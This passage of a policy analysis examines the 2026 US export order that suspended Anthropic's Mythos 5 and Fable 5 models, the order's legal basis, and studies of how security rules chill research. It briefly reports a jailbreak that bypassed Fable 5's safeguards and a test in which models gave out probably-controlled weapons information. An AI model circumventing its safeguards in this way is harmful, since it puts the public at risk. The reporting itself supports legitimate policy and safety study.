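Lutnick loosened the order in a second letter on June 26. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, according to the letter's text as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day.

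| Dates | Anthropic's foreign employees | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| June 12–26 | Needed a license for both models | Had neither model |
| June 26–30 | Could use Mythos 5 but needed a license for Fable 5 | Approved organizations began to regain Mythos 5 |
| From June 30 | Needed no license for either model | Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 |

For four days, foreign researchers at Anthropic were allowed to use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. This was more likely because Commerce was still negotiating over Fable 5's public release than because it had ranked the two models by how dangerous they would be in an employee's hands.

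Fable 5 remained suspended until July 1, according to Anthropic's timeline, and Fortune (2026) found no change to the Fable 5 restrictions in the June 26 letter. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) wrongly reported on June 24 that Anthropic had restored the model the week before, with nationality checks.

Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce had lifted the limits on both models. In July, S&P Global (2026) wrote that the government had only "partially reversed" the restriction, which describes the June 26 letter but not the outcome. The confusion may have arisen because Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other partners should get Mythos 5, although by then it no longer needed a license.

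### The government's case

Lutnick acted because officials feared that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was plausible because Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and somebody had just found a way past one of them.

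Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts a disagreement about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it as making a cyberweapon operable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and wrote that it consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

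Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its results are specific enough for others to check. Officials' public explanations were much vaguer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of the Commerce Department handles such assessments.

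The jailbreak concern, even if correct, does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's employees. A Russian intelligence officer could have used Fable 5 from abroad with a false account, which is a much more obvious route than a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office. No concern about any employee appears in the published parts of the letter. Lutnick may simply have used the standard definition of a foreign person, which covers staff on visas unless someone exempts them.

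But the inclusion may also have been deliberate. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, and industry objections kept the idea out of the President's June 2 executive order. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* attributes this account to reporting by The Information, a technology news site.

### Is using a model an export?

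Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was the 2018 export-control statute, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

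Both grounds assume that someone exports a controlled item when a foreigner uses a model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

Export law fits the weights best, because whoever has them has the model. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights alone, the government's strongest legal theory, would therefore not have affected ordinary customers. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign researchers, restricting internal research more directly than the government's other theories would.

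Access to the running model is a much weaker basis. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act that January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked it. The House vote makes the government's position harder to defend, though it is not conclusive, since Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency already claims.

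Foreign employees who only send prompts to the model are in a similar position to customers. The deemed-export rule applies when someone "releases" technology to them, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether a model's reply releases the model itself. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

Commerce could answer that people can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay replies that programmers can also work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled programs.

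It is also unclear whether a model is "technology", since the statute limits that term to information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item that requires Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and cannot have referred to systems like these.

The order was also far broader than the danger that Lutnick named. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian lawyer.

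Kessler told the House committee that the order did not go through interagency review and did not need to, because the State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications but not necessarily is-informed letters. In 2022, by contrast, those three departments cleared the decision to exempt foreign employees from the advanced-chip controls. Without interagency review of the order, officials who had weighed the value of foreign staff to chip work had no formal chance to raise the same point about AI models.

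Members of both parties questioned Kessler about making policy this way. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to private letters replacing public rules that apply to every company. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

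### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software to help lawyers draft documents, used Fable 5 to build its product. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued in the federal court in Washington, in a case to which Anthropic was not a party. It asked a judge to throw out the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that Legion also planned to seek a preliminary court order to stop enforcement.

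*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether remote access is an export. Kessler told the House committee later that month that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for releasing models. An AI company planning a project has to allow for another letter like the first, even if a court might eventually find it unlawful.

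### Effects on customers

The shutdown for American customers fits the narrow definition of chilling well. They were free to use both models but lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from people who needed a license. The company had little choice, since one mistake might have brought criminal penalties.

Some of the lost work was research. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier in June, and many were using it to look for flaws in their own systems and test their defenses. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the order cut short an early period of experiments. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions, and the number of signers later passed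 150. They complained mainly that the order had taken the best models away from the people who fix software.

Legion said the order did "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business and sidelined its engineers, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. A company seeking an urgent court order has a strong incentive to describe its losses that way. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so Legion's engineers still had capable tools, though not the latest one.

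William Reinsch, a former under secretary who ran export controls at Commerce, warned in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own. He cited satellites and encryption as earlier examples. The 18-day shutdown alone is unlikely to have had much of this effect, but foreign buyers may reasonably fear another shutdown.

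Others predicted that AI companies would stop cooperating with the government. An unnamed legal expert asked in Bloomberg Government why any developer would volunteer for testing if the results could lead to an order like this. Anthropic instead promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Both companies may have cooperated only because they feared something worse. OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable, according to Axios' account of the June 26 letter.

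### Effects inside laboratories

There is much less evidence about research inside AI companies. News reports that discuss employees describe confusion and worry, but they do not identify a halted project, a researcher who had to change jobs, a recruit who went elsewhere, or another company that restricted its own foreign staff.

The most detailed account comes from the New York Times, as retold in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Anthropic's executives had less than 90 minutes to remove the models, and their explanations to staff changed several times. Nearly a week later, many workers still did not understand the reason for the order. One asked colleagues at what point it would "just feel like they don't want us to exist". These details show low morale, which could eventually lead people to leave, but they don't show that anyone left.

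The number of employees the order affected is unclear. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* stated that many of Anthropic's employees were foreign nationals but gave no number. A Reuters story carried by LBC noted that the co-founder Chris Olah and the researchers Andrej Karpathy and Amanda Askell were born abroad. Reuters could not establish their citizenship, and Anthropic would not comment on whether such staff would lose access. Their birth abroad does not show whether the order applied to them, since any of them may have become a US citizen or permanent resident.

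Rozenshtein worried that a control on the weights would keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Anthropic did fix them during the dispute, by training a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether foreign staff had to stay out of that work or whether it went more slowly without them.

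The dispute used up some research time. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and the company agreed to set up teams to work on the government's priorities. These were compliance burdens, since the staff were still working, but not on projects Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic also doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams, but it did so in the month before the launch, so the order cannot have been the reason.

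The lack of documented losses is weak evidence that there were none. Few hiring decisions would have changed visibly in 18 days, and researchers could have switched to an older model for two weeks without abandoning any work. Anthropic also had reasons to keep quiet about any losses, because it had filed confidentially for a public offering and was trying to repair relations with the administration.

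The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a report by The Information about a message that Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, sent to staff that weekend. Kwon wrote that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. This secondhand account suggests that OpenAI took the threat to its foreign staff seriously, but it does not indicate that the company changed what those employees could see.

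An employer could comply with such an order more easily than a website could. Anthropic could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in an evening, but a company can find out which of its own staff are foreign persons. It could then exclude only those researchers and keep its American researchers at work. An order applied inside a laboratory would therefore be less likely to restrict people it did not cover, although the foreign researchers would lose just as much.

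### Can a model's answer be controlled technology?

Although Commerce lifted the order, AI companies may still need licenses for some of their foreign employees' work. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answers can be controlled technology. Export rules define technology and technical data by their content, so a usable design for a missile guidance system would fall under them whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it.

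The Law Reform Institute tested whether this could already happen. Its researchers worked with an expert who had analyzed for the State Department which items the arms rules cover. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of military items. In at least one category, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled.

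This was a proof of concept. Nobody built the items to check the answers, and the institute withheld the categories to avoid helping people evade the rules, which also makes the results hard to verify. "Probably controlled" was an expert judgment, not an official ruling. The result is still plausible, and the models companies use internally may be more capable and have fewer safeguards than the public ones.

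Suppose a French citizen on a work visa asks an unreleased model a series of technical questions to test whether it could help someone build a weapon. One answer contains details that require a license to export to France. On this argument, the company has made a deemed export, even if export controls don't cover the model itself and nobody knew in advance what it would answer.

The exclusion for published information would often protect the company, because models learn largely from public text. But a model can combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published, and giving one person that answer does not publish it. An expert may need hours to tell whether a particular answer is controlled, so no company could have experts check every reply.

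A cautious employer might respond by barring foreign staff from unreleased models altogether. Most of their questions to the models would never produce anything controlled, so the ban would block much lawful work. That would be a clear case of chilling, though it is only a possibility so far.

### Vetting and logging instead of a nationality bar

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes avoiding that by having AI companies write the kind of technology control plans that chip makers and defense contractors have long written, with two changes to suit AI.

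The first is to record what employees ask a model and what it answers. In other industries a company logs who opened which file, but an internal model can generate controlled information that no file contains. The records would discourage misuse and help the company report violations.

The second is to vet people according to the harm that their access could do:

| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
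|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | A check of immigration status and of government lists of restricted parties |
| Using unreleased models, or testing models for weapons and hacking abilities | A review of travel, contacts and business ties with certain countries |
| Able to move raw weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review based on security-clearance guidelines and continuous checks |

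The middle group may be much larger than the proposal implies. Many researchers at an AI company routinely use unreleased models, so the "ordinary" group might consist mostly of people outside research. A review of contacts could also bring nationality back indirectly. Under the arms rules it draws on, continuing contact with a country's nationals is a possible warning sign, and a Chinese engineer who phones home every week has such contact. But a reviewer could still clear the engineer, whereas the June order made no such distinction.

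The case for this effort is that American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. The article cites CSET's estimate that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, in which 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. By the same account, 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions.

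These figures support the general point, but they overstate how many people a nationality bar would affect. The 70% includes Americans who studied abroad, naturalized citizens and permanent residents, none of whom are foreign persons. The conference figures cover researchers in universities as well as companies. AI companies do not publish how many of their researchers hold temporary visas, which is the number that matters most.

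Vetting would not have prevented the June shutdown, because it does not identify customers, but it might have helped employees. Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 once he had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, though he did not describe those safeguards publicly. A company that already had a control plan in operation could have asked for that exemption on the first day.

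### The costs that the proposal concedes

Privacy law is one obstacle to vetting staff. California, where most leading AI companies are headquartered, requires an employer that orders certain outside background investigations to tell the employee, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they would have to reveal what counterintelligence specialists had found. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation. A week before the June 12 letter, a presidential memorandum had permitted security agencies to help AI companies vet staff. Congress could also override the state requirements for a few sensitive jobs. Either solution would make it harder for a researcher who lost access to find out why or to correct a mistake.

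Some employees would still need individual licenses, with the usual cost and wait. Exceptions in the EAR let companies share some technology with citizens of partner countries without applying for a license, but no comparable exception covers citizens of China, the largest source of foreign-trained researchers at this level. According to the article, a good control plan would probably limit these cases to a small set of jobs.

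The arms rules are harder to satisfy because the State Department's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals, and a company cannot always know beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under the arms rules or the more lenient Commerce rules. The article therefore accepts that companies may have to exclude some employees from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model. For a Chinese citizen who specializes in those tests, exclusion would have much the same effect as the ban the proposal is meant to replace, although the researcher could still use the models for other work.

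## Studies that measure how security restrictions change research

Most of the evidence so far is testimony, such as GAO's interviews with universities, or counts of licenses and contract clauses. Measuring how much a rule reduces research requires comparing people it affects with similar people it doesn't. No published study appears to have done this for the deemed-export rule's effect on publications, patents, hiring or collaboration. None appears to have done it for university research under the arms rules (ITAR) either.

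The closest available studies measure how researchers were affected by federal investigations of scientists with ties to China, the blacklisting of Chinese universities, and secrecy orders on patents during the Second World War. Some of these studies are strong, but none measures the effect of licensing.

### Research on export controls themselves

The closest evidence on the arms rules comes from two surveys of space companies in 2007. The Space Foundation ran one because much of the earlier evidence was anecdotal. The Air Force Research Laboratory led the other, the Defense Department's assessment of lost sales, which drew 202 responses from 274 companies, according to CSIS. The response rate was good, but the companies were estimating their own losses from rules they wanted to change.

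CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no impact of recent chip controls on innovation. This is some evidence against the idea that any tightening of export controls damages research. But BIS exempted foreign employees from the main chip controls of October 2022, so the result can't show how requiring licenses for those employees would have affected innovation.

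A commercial survey of 240 faculty members, mostly at research universities and medical schools, found that 44% knew nothing about their university's export-control policy (*Survey of STEM Faculty in Higher Education, Experience of Export Controls*). Faculty who don't know about a policy are unlikely to drop a project because of it, although their university may turn the project down.

### Fear after the China Initiative

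In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics were about failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications rather than spying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. The department dropped the program's name in early 2022.

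Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

Of the 445 survey respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. This is close to the narrow definition of chilling, because applying for a grant is lawful and they were afraid of breaking a rule by accident. But the survey measured only fears and intentions, not whether anyone stopped applying.

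The survey also had no comparison group. Xie and colleagues ran it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to the arrest of an MIT engineer whose charges prosecutors later dropped. They warn that their sample and the way people answer such questions both probably exaggerate the Initiative's effect. When asked why they felt unsafe, almost as many respondents cited anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) as government investigations (67%).

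A 2021 survey by Lee and Li covered 1,949 researchers at top US universities. About 51% of the scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others, according to *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024).

The same survey found that 16% of the scientists who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, *Scientific Isolation?*, 2025). The most common reason, which 61% gave, was to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the Initiative. If that 61% is a share of those who ended or suspended a collaboration, about one in ten scientists who had recently done research involving China did so for this reason.

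### Lost funding and output

Other studies use publication and grant records instead of surveying scientists. The two most relevant to American laboratories are *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) and *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
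|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China | 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries only | Lost output: 2% fewer biomedical papers and 10% fewer citations to them |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese colleagues | 13,685 similar scientists with partners elsewhere | Lost funding: 17.5% less federal money a year. Changed behavior: larger shifts to new topics |
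| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese graduate students and US-based scientists | Students and scientists of other ethnicities | Changed behavior: 15% less likely to enter a US doctoral program. Lost output: 2–6% fewer papers |
| Aghion and colleagues | China-based researchers who often published with Americans | China-based researchers who often published with Europeans | Lost output: 6% fewer citations a year |

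All four studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. In Jia and colleagues' raw averages, a year's papers by an affected scientist had collected 384 citations if published before the investigations and 147 if published afterwards. For the comparison group, the figures were 114 and 48. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so the averages fell in both groups, by 62% for affected scientists and 58% for the comparison group. The affected group therefore ended up about 9% lower than if its citations had fallen at the comparison group's rate. Adjusting for differences between the groups raises the estimate to about 10%.

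The 2% loss in the number of papers was small, about one biomedical paper every eight years for the average affected scientist. The loss in citations was larger but harder to interpret, because Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the papers were weaker or other scientists avoided citing them.

The study's interviews with 12 scientists suggest several causes. NIH had suspended two scientists' funding for several years, which is a direct penalty. Others knew they could lawfully keep both their federal grants and their Chinese partners, but worried that any reporting mistake would attract scrutiny. Publication counts combine this kind of chilling with the effects of direct penalties. The overall effect was no larger at universities with publicly reported investigations, which suggests that general caution mattered more than what happened to the people under investigation.

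The pandemic is the main alternative explanation. It can't explain all of the decline, which began in 2019 and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money.

Li and colleagues' funding result is also ambiguous. Grant records show that affected scientists received less federal money, but not whether they applied less often or agencies turned them down more often. Only a drop in applications would be chilling. The scientists also moved to new topics before winning any new grant, so new funding alone does not explain the move. By the end of 2021, 8% of the affected group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the comparison group.

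Flynn and colleagues date the start of the change to 2016, when anti-Chinese rhetoric grew in American politics, and find effects before the China Initiative began, which makes it harder to blame the investigations alone. Ethnically Chinese students who were not from China also became less likely to choose American programs, so the cause seems to have been suspicion of ethnically Chinese people during a wider political break. Flynn and colleagues call this a chilling effect, but a student who studies elsewhere because of hostility is not avoiding a rule.

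Jia and colleagues found no earlier decline in citations among the scientists they studied. The two results can both be true, because one study groups scientists by their past co-authors and the other by ethnicity.

Evidence from China is more mixed. Aghion and colleagues treat everything the Trump administration did in 2018 to restrict research with China as a single shock, so they can't separate the effects of individual measures. They acknowledge that Li and Wang (2024) used a similar design and found a considerably smaller effect. Flynn and colleagues found no significant drop in the number of papers by China-based scientists who had relied heavily on American research.

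### Suspicion without a legal restriction

*Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effects of suspicion from those of licensing. The researchers asked 7,154 US-based scientists to judge a hypothetical proposal to the National Science Foundation (NSF), randomly varying the field and whether the foreign partner was in Germany or China. Every version stated that the project had passed peer review, was unclassified and was not subject to export controls.

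When the project had a German partner, 47.5% of the scientists would have funded it without extra conditions, compared with 29.7% when the partner was Chinese. Most of the difference came from scientists who wanted additional safeguards, and outright rejections rose only from 1.9% to 4.5%. Unconditional support fell much more among 1,249 officials and other policy specialists, from 68.2% to 27.6%.

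The experiment measures judgments about hypothetical proposals, not fear or lost work, and Germany is close to a best case for a foreign partner. But it shows that scientists treat Chinese partners differently even when they know no export license is needed. If real reviewers do the same, some of the funding that Li and colleagues found missing may have been lost because proposals fared worse in review, not because scientists were afraid to apply.

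### Chinese universities on the Entity List

Studies of the Entity List bear more directly on export law. A listing restricts exports to a university but does not forbid Americans from coauthoring papers with its researchers, so a drop in joint papers after a listing could partly reflect people avoiding lawful work.

*The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) examines about 350,000 collaborative papers from seven Chinese universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense". All seven were on the list by the end of 2020. Their joint papers with American institutions increased from 2007 to 2019 and then fell, while those with other countries kept increasing until 2023. This contrast makes it unlikely that the pandemic alone explains the fall.

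The study can't show that the listing caused the change. The US was also denying visas to more students and staff from these universities, and the China Initiative was under way. Lu and Xiao did not compare the seven with similar Chinese universities that BIS had not listed. They describe their findings as preliminary and say they have not yet quantified the causal effect.

National figures are also inconclusive. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found that China's joint papers with the United States fell more than those with the European Union, and that the fall began in 2019, before the pandemic. But *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that China's international collaboration overall kept growing slowly, and that its share of Chinese research fell mainly because purely domestic research grew faster. Collaboration dropped in fields such as psychology and nursing but not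 in computer science, materials science or engineering, where security rules should matter most. These figures include all of China's partners, so they could hide a shift from American partners to others, like the one at the seven universities.

NSF plans to ban the projects it funds from cooperating with organizations on the Entity List or a similar Defense Department list, starting in fiscal year 2027, according to *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* (Tang, 2026). Tang, writing in a Chinese newspaper, predicts that American academics will become less willing to work with China in general. If the ban takes effect, researchers may get a cleaner test of this kind of chilling by checking whether Americans also drop partners at Chinese universities that are on neither list.

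### Secret patents in the Second World War

The patent evidence is older, but it concerns a rule about information rather than suspicion of a group. During World War II, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, or about one in 25. Each order suspended the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention. Inventors could not appeal, and those who violated an order could go to prison. The government canceled nearly all the orders in November 1945.

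*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) compares companies and other patent owners before and after World War II, according to how many of their wartime patent applications had become secret. The main sample is 727 pairs of an owner and a technology field. After allowing for prewar differences, owners whose applications in a field had all become secret were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than owners with almost no secret applications. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–1960.

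The effect came from owners without wartime government research contracts, and Gross found no clear change among contractors. The effect was largest for owners with fewer than 20 prewar patents. A small company with no government customer had few ways to earn money from a secret invention.

This change in behavior resembles chilling because owners stayed away from fields after the secrecy orders had ended. But the reason may have been cost rather than fear, since a company that had moved its researchers to other work might have found it too expensive to move them back. In 1951, Congress renewed the power to issue secrecy orders, so anyone who still worried about them had some reason to.

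Secrecy also seems to have delayed other people's inventions, but only those that built on patents whose owners had no government research contracts. Gross found that, relative to other patents of the same age and field, these owners' secret patents from 1945, which stayed secret for only months, were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference faded among later inventions, so the work that built on these patents was probably delayed rather than lost. Gross found no detectable effect for contractors' patents, or for all secret patents taken together. The secrecy orders also seem to have limited the spread of information, since new technical terms from secret patents spread more widely only after 1945.

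The main weakness is that Gross observes patents rather than research, so some companies may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead. Gross thinks a real cut in research is more likely, because small companies reacted most, whereas large companies would have been more likely to switch to trade secrets. The total loss may have been limited, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war.

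A secrecy order was also much harsher than a deemed-export license requirement, because it could keep an invention off the market entirely. Du Pont's product catalogs from 1944 and 1946 contained almost no new chemical terms from secret patents. A company that needs a deemed-export license can still develop and sell its product, as long as it controls which employees see the technology.

### Why the investigation results are not estimates of licensing

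The 10% fall in citations should not be cited as an effect of deemed-export rules. The investigations mostly concerned what scientists had told their funders, whereas the deemed-export rule concerns what technology they share and with whom. The two also affected different people, since a Chinese-born US citizen needs no deemed-export license but could still be investigated. The risks differed greatly as well. Scientists under investigation could lose their laboratories, while BIS rejected fewer than 1% of deemed-export applications in the 2000s.

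The deemed-export rule is a poor explanation for a sudden drop after 2018, because laboratories had worked under it for decades. Licensing could still have contributed in some fields. Jia and colleagues found larger losses in fields where collaboration with China was more common, including nanotechnology and materials engineering, which can involve controlled technology.

If the investigations, with their prosecutions and lost grants, reduced affected scientists' papers by only about 2%, routine licensing probably doesn't have a larger average effect across universities. Most university research does not involve deemed exports, as Stony Brook University tells its staff.

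A small average effect could still include serious losses for a few researchers. If the rule affected one researcher in a hundred, and each of them published a third fewer papers, average output would fall by about 0.3%. Jia and colleagues studied 113,000 scientists, and their estimate for biomedical papers still had a standard error of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, so a study of that size could easily miss such a loss.

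### A study that could isolate the deemed-export effect

A better study would focus on a narrow field where the rule changed. BIS's September 2024 controls make such a study possible because they required licenses for newly hired Chinese citizens in advanced transistor work but only reports for those in quantum computing.

Suppose Chinese citizens on visas made up 20% of new research hires in both fields before the change. Two years later the share is 12% in advanced transistors and 17% in quantum computing. Political tension and visa problems affect both fields, so they might explain a decline of three points in each. The other five points of the decline in advanced transistors would be an estimate of the extra effect of requiring a license instead of a report. The estimate would be reliable only if hiring in the two fields had followed similar trends before 2024 and no other change had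 affected just one of them.

Not all of that five-point fall would be chilling, since BIS intended much of it. The best evidence of chilling would come from people who need no license, such as permanent residents born in China. If companies also hired fewer of them for transistor work than for quantum work, they would be avoiding people they could lawfully hire.

A second design would follow individual engineers as they move from a visa to permanent residency. The deemed-export rule then stops applying to them, but their skills and country of birth stay the same. Because a green card also makes it easier to change jobs, the study would need to compare them with engineers in uncontrolled fields who got green cards at the same time. If the engineers in controlled fields then joined more projects or filed more patents than the comparison group, the difference would suggest how much the rule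 had held them back.

Publication databases can't support either study. Li and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues had to infer ethnicity from names, which can't distinguish a US citizen from a visa holder. Researchers would need these records:

- each person's citizenship and immigration status, with dates
- job applicants as well as hires
- the export-control classification of each project
- all license applications, including those that companies withdrew or BIS returned
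- patents and internal project records, since companies publish little of their secret research

The government has some of this information in employers' visa petitions and BIS's license files. BIS has also drawn up a questionnaire for universities about whether they use technology control plans. But only companies know whom they interviewed and which projects they dropped, and they would probably share those records only under strict confidentiality. Few companies make chips with these transistors, so even with complete records, researchers might be able to detect an effect only if it were large.

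## Does the precedent carry over to internal AI research?

No study has isolated how much research the deemed-export rule prevents, so anyone who cites the rule as an argument against new AI controls has to reason from cases. The argument needs three premises: export rules deterred lawful research, identifiable features of the rules caused this, and controls on internal AI research would share those features. The rules did deter some lawful work, and the cases provide good clues about why. But most controls now proposed for AI companies work quite differently from an export license.

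### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Who bore the burden | Edge of the rule | Penalty | Safe harbor | Evidence of chilling | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Sharing spacecraft parts, data or help with foreigners | University space groups, small suppliers | Unclear | Civil and criminal | University exclusion that left out hardware | Fair: named projects, no count | Most satellites returned to Commerce |
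| Laboratory equipment, 2004–2007 | Teaching a foreigner to use a listed machine | Universities, had it passed | Turned on "and" or "or" | Ordinary export penalties | Covered results, not instruments | Weak: predictions | BIS dropped the change |
| Restricted contracts | A clause limiting publication or foreign staff | Universities with defense money | Unclear: universities read the same clause differently | Lost exclusion; prison for Roth | Freedom to publish | Fair: up to 31 refused awards, many on principle | New guidance in 2008, new clause in 2013 |
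| Company licenses | A foreign employee seeing listed technology | Technology companies, visa holders | Detailed but hard to apply | Fines, loss of export privileges | None for secret work | Weak on projects, good on overcautious hiring | Faster processing |
| Encryption and intrusion software | Posting code, discussing a flaw | Cryptographers, security researchers | Broad for encryption, unclear for intrusion software | Civil and criminal | None for online encryption code at first | Good but small: sworn statements, one contest sponsor | Notice instead of a license; exempt activities |
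| Chip, quantum and AI model controls | A foreign employee seeing newly listed technology | Some new hires | Fairly clear | Ordinary export penalties | Exemption for many employees | Untested: officials' predictions | Built in from the start |
| June 2026 order | Any foreign person using two models | Anthropic's customers and foreign staff | Clear about people, unclear in law | Civil and criminal | None at first | Good for customers, none for laboratories | Commerce exempted staff from one limit, then lifted both |

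In every case, the government was concerned about who might learn something. American citizens could usually still do the research, though they could not always publish it or share it with a colleague. Most proposals for AI companies instead concern what a company does with a model, regardless of who is using it.

The most effective reforms exempted particular people or activities, as the rules on intrusion software eventually did. Moving a technology to a more lenient list, as the satellite reform did, worked less well. Organizations that rarely dealt with the rules, such as universities and small suppliers, fared worse than large companies that often applied for licenses.

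The evidence is thinnest for company laboratories, the organizations that most resemble AI companies. Most of the named losses come from universities and a public hacking contest. For company laboratories, the record contains application counts and a few settlements over discriminatory hiring, but hardly any abandoned projects. Companies may have lost less or had less reason to talk about their losses.

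### Who makes the objection, and who answers it

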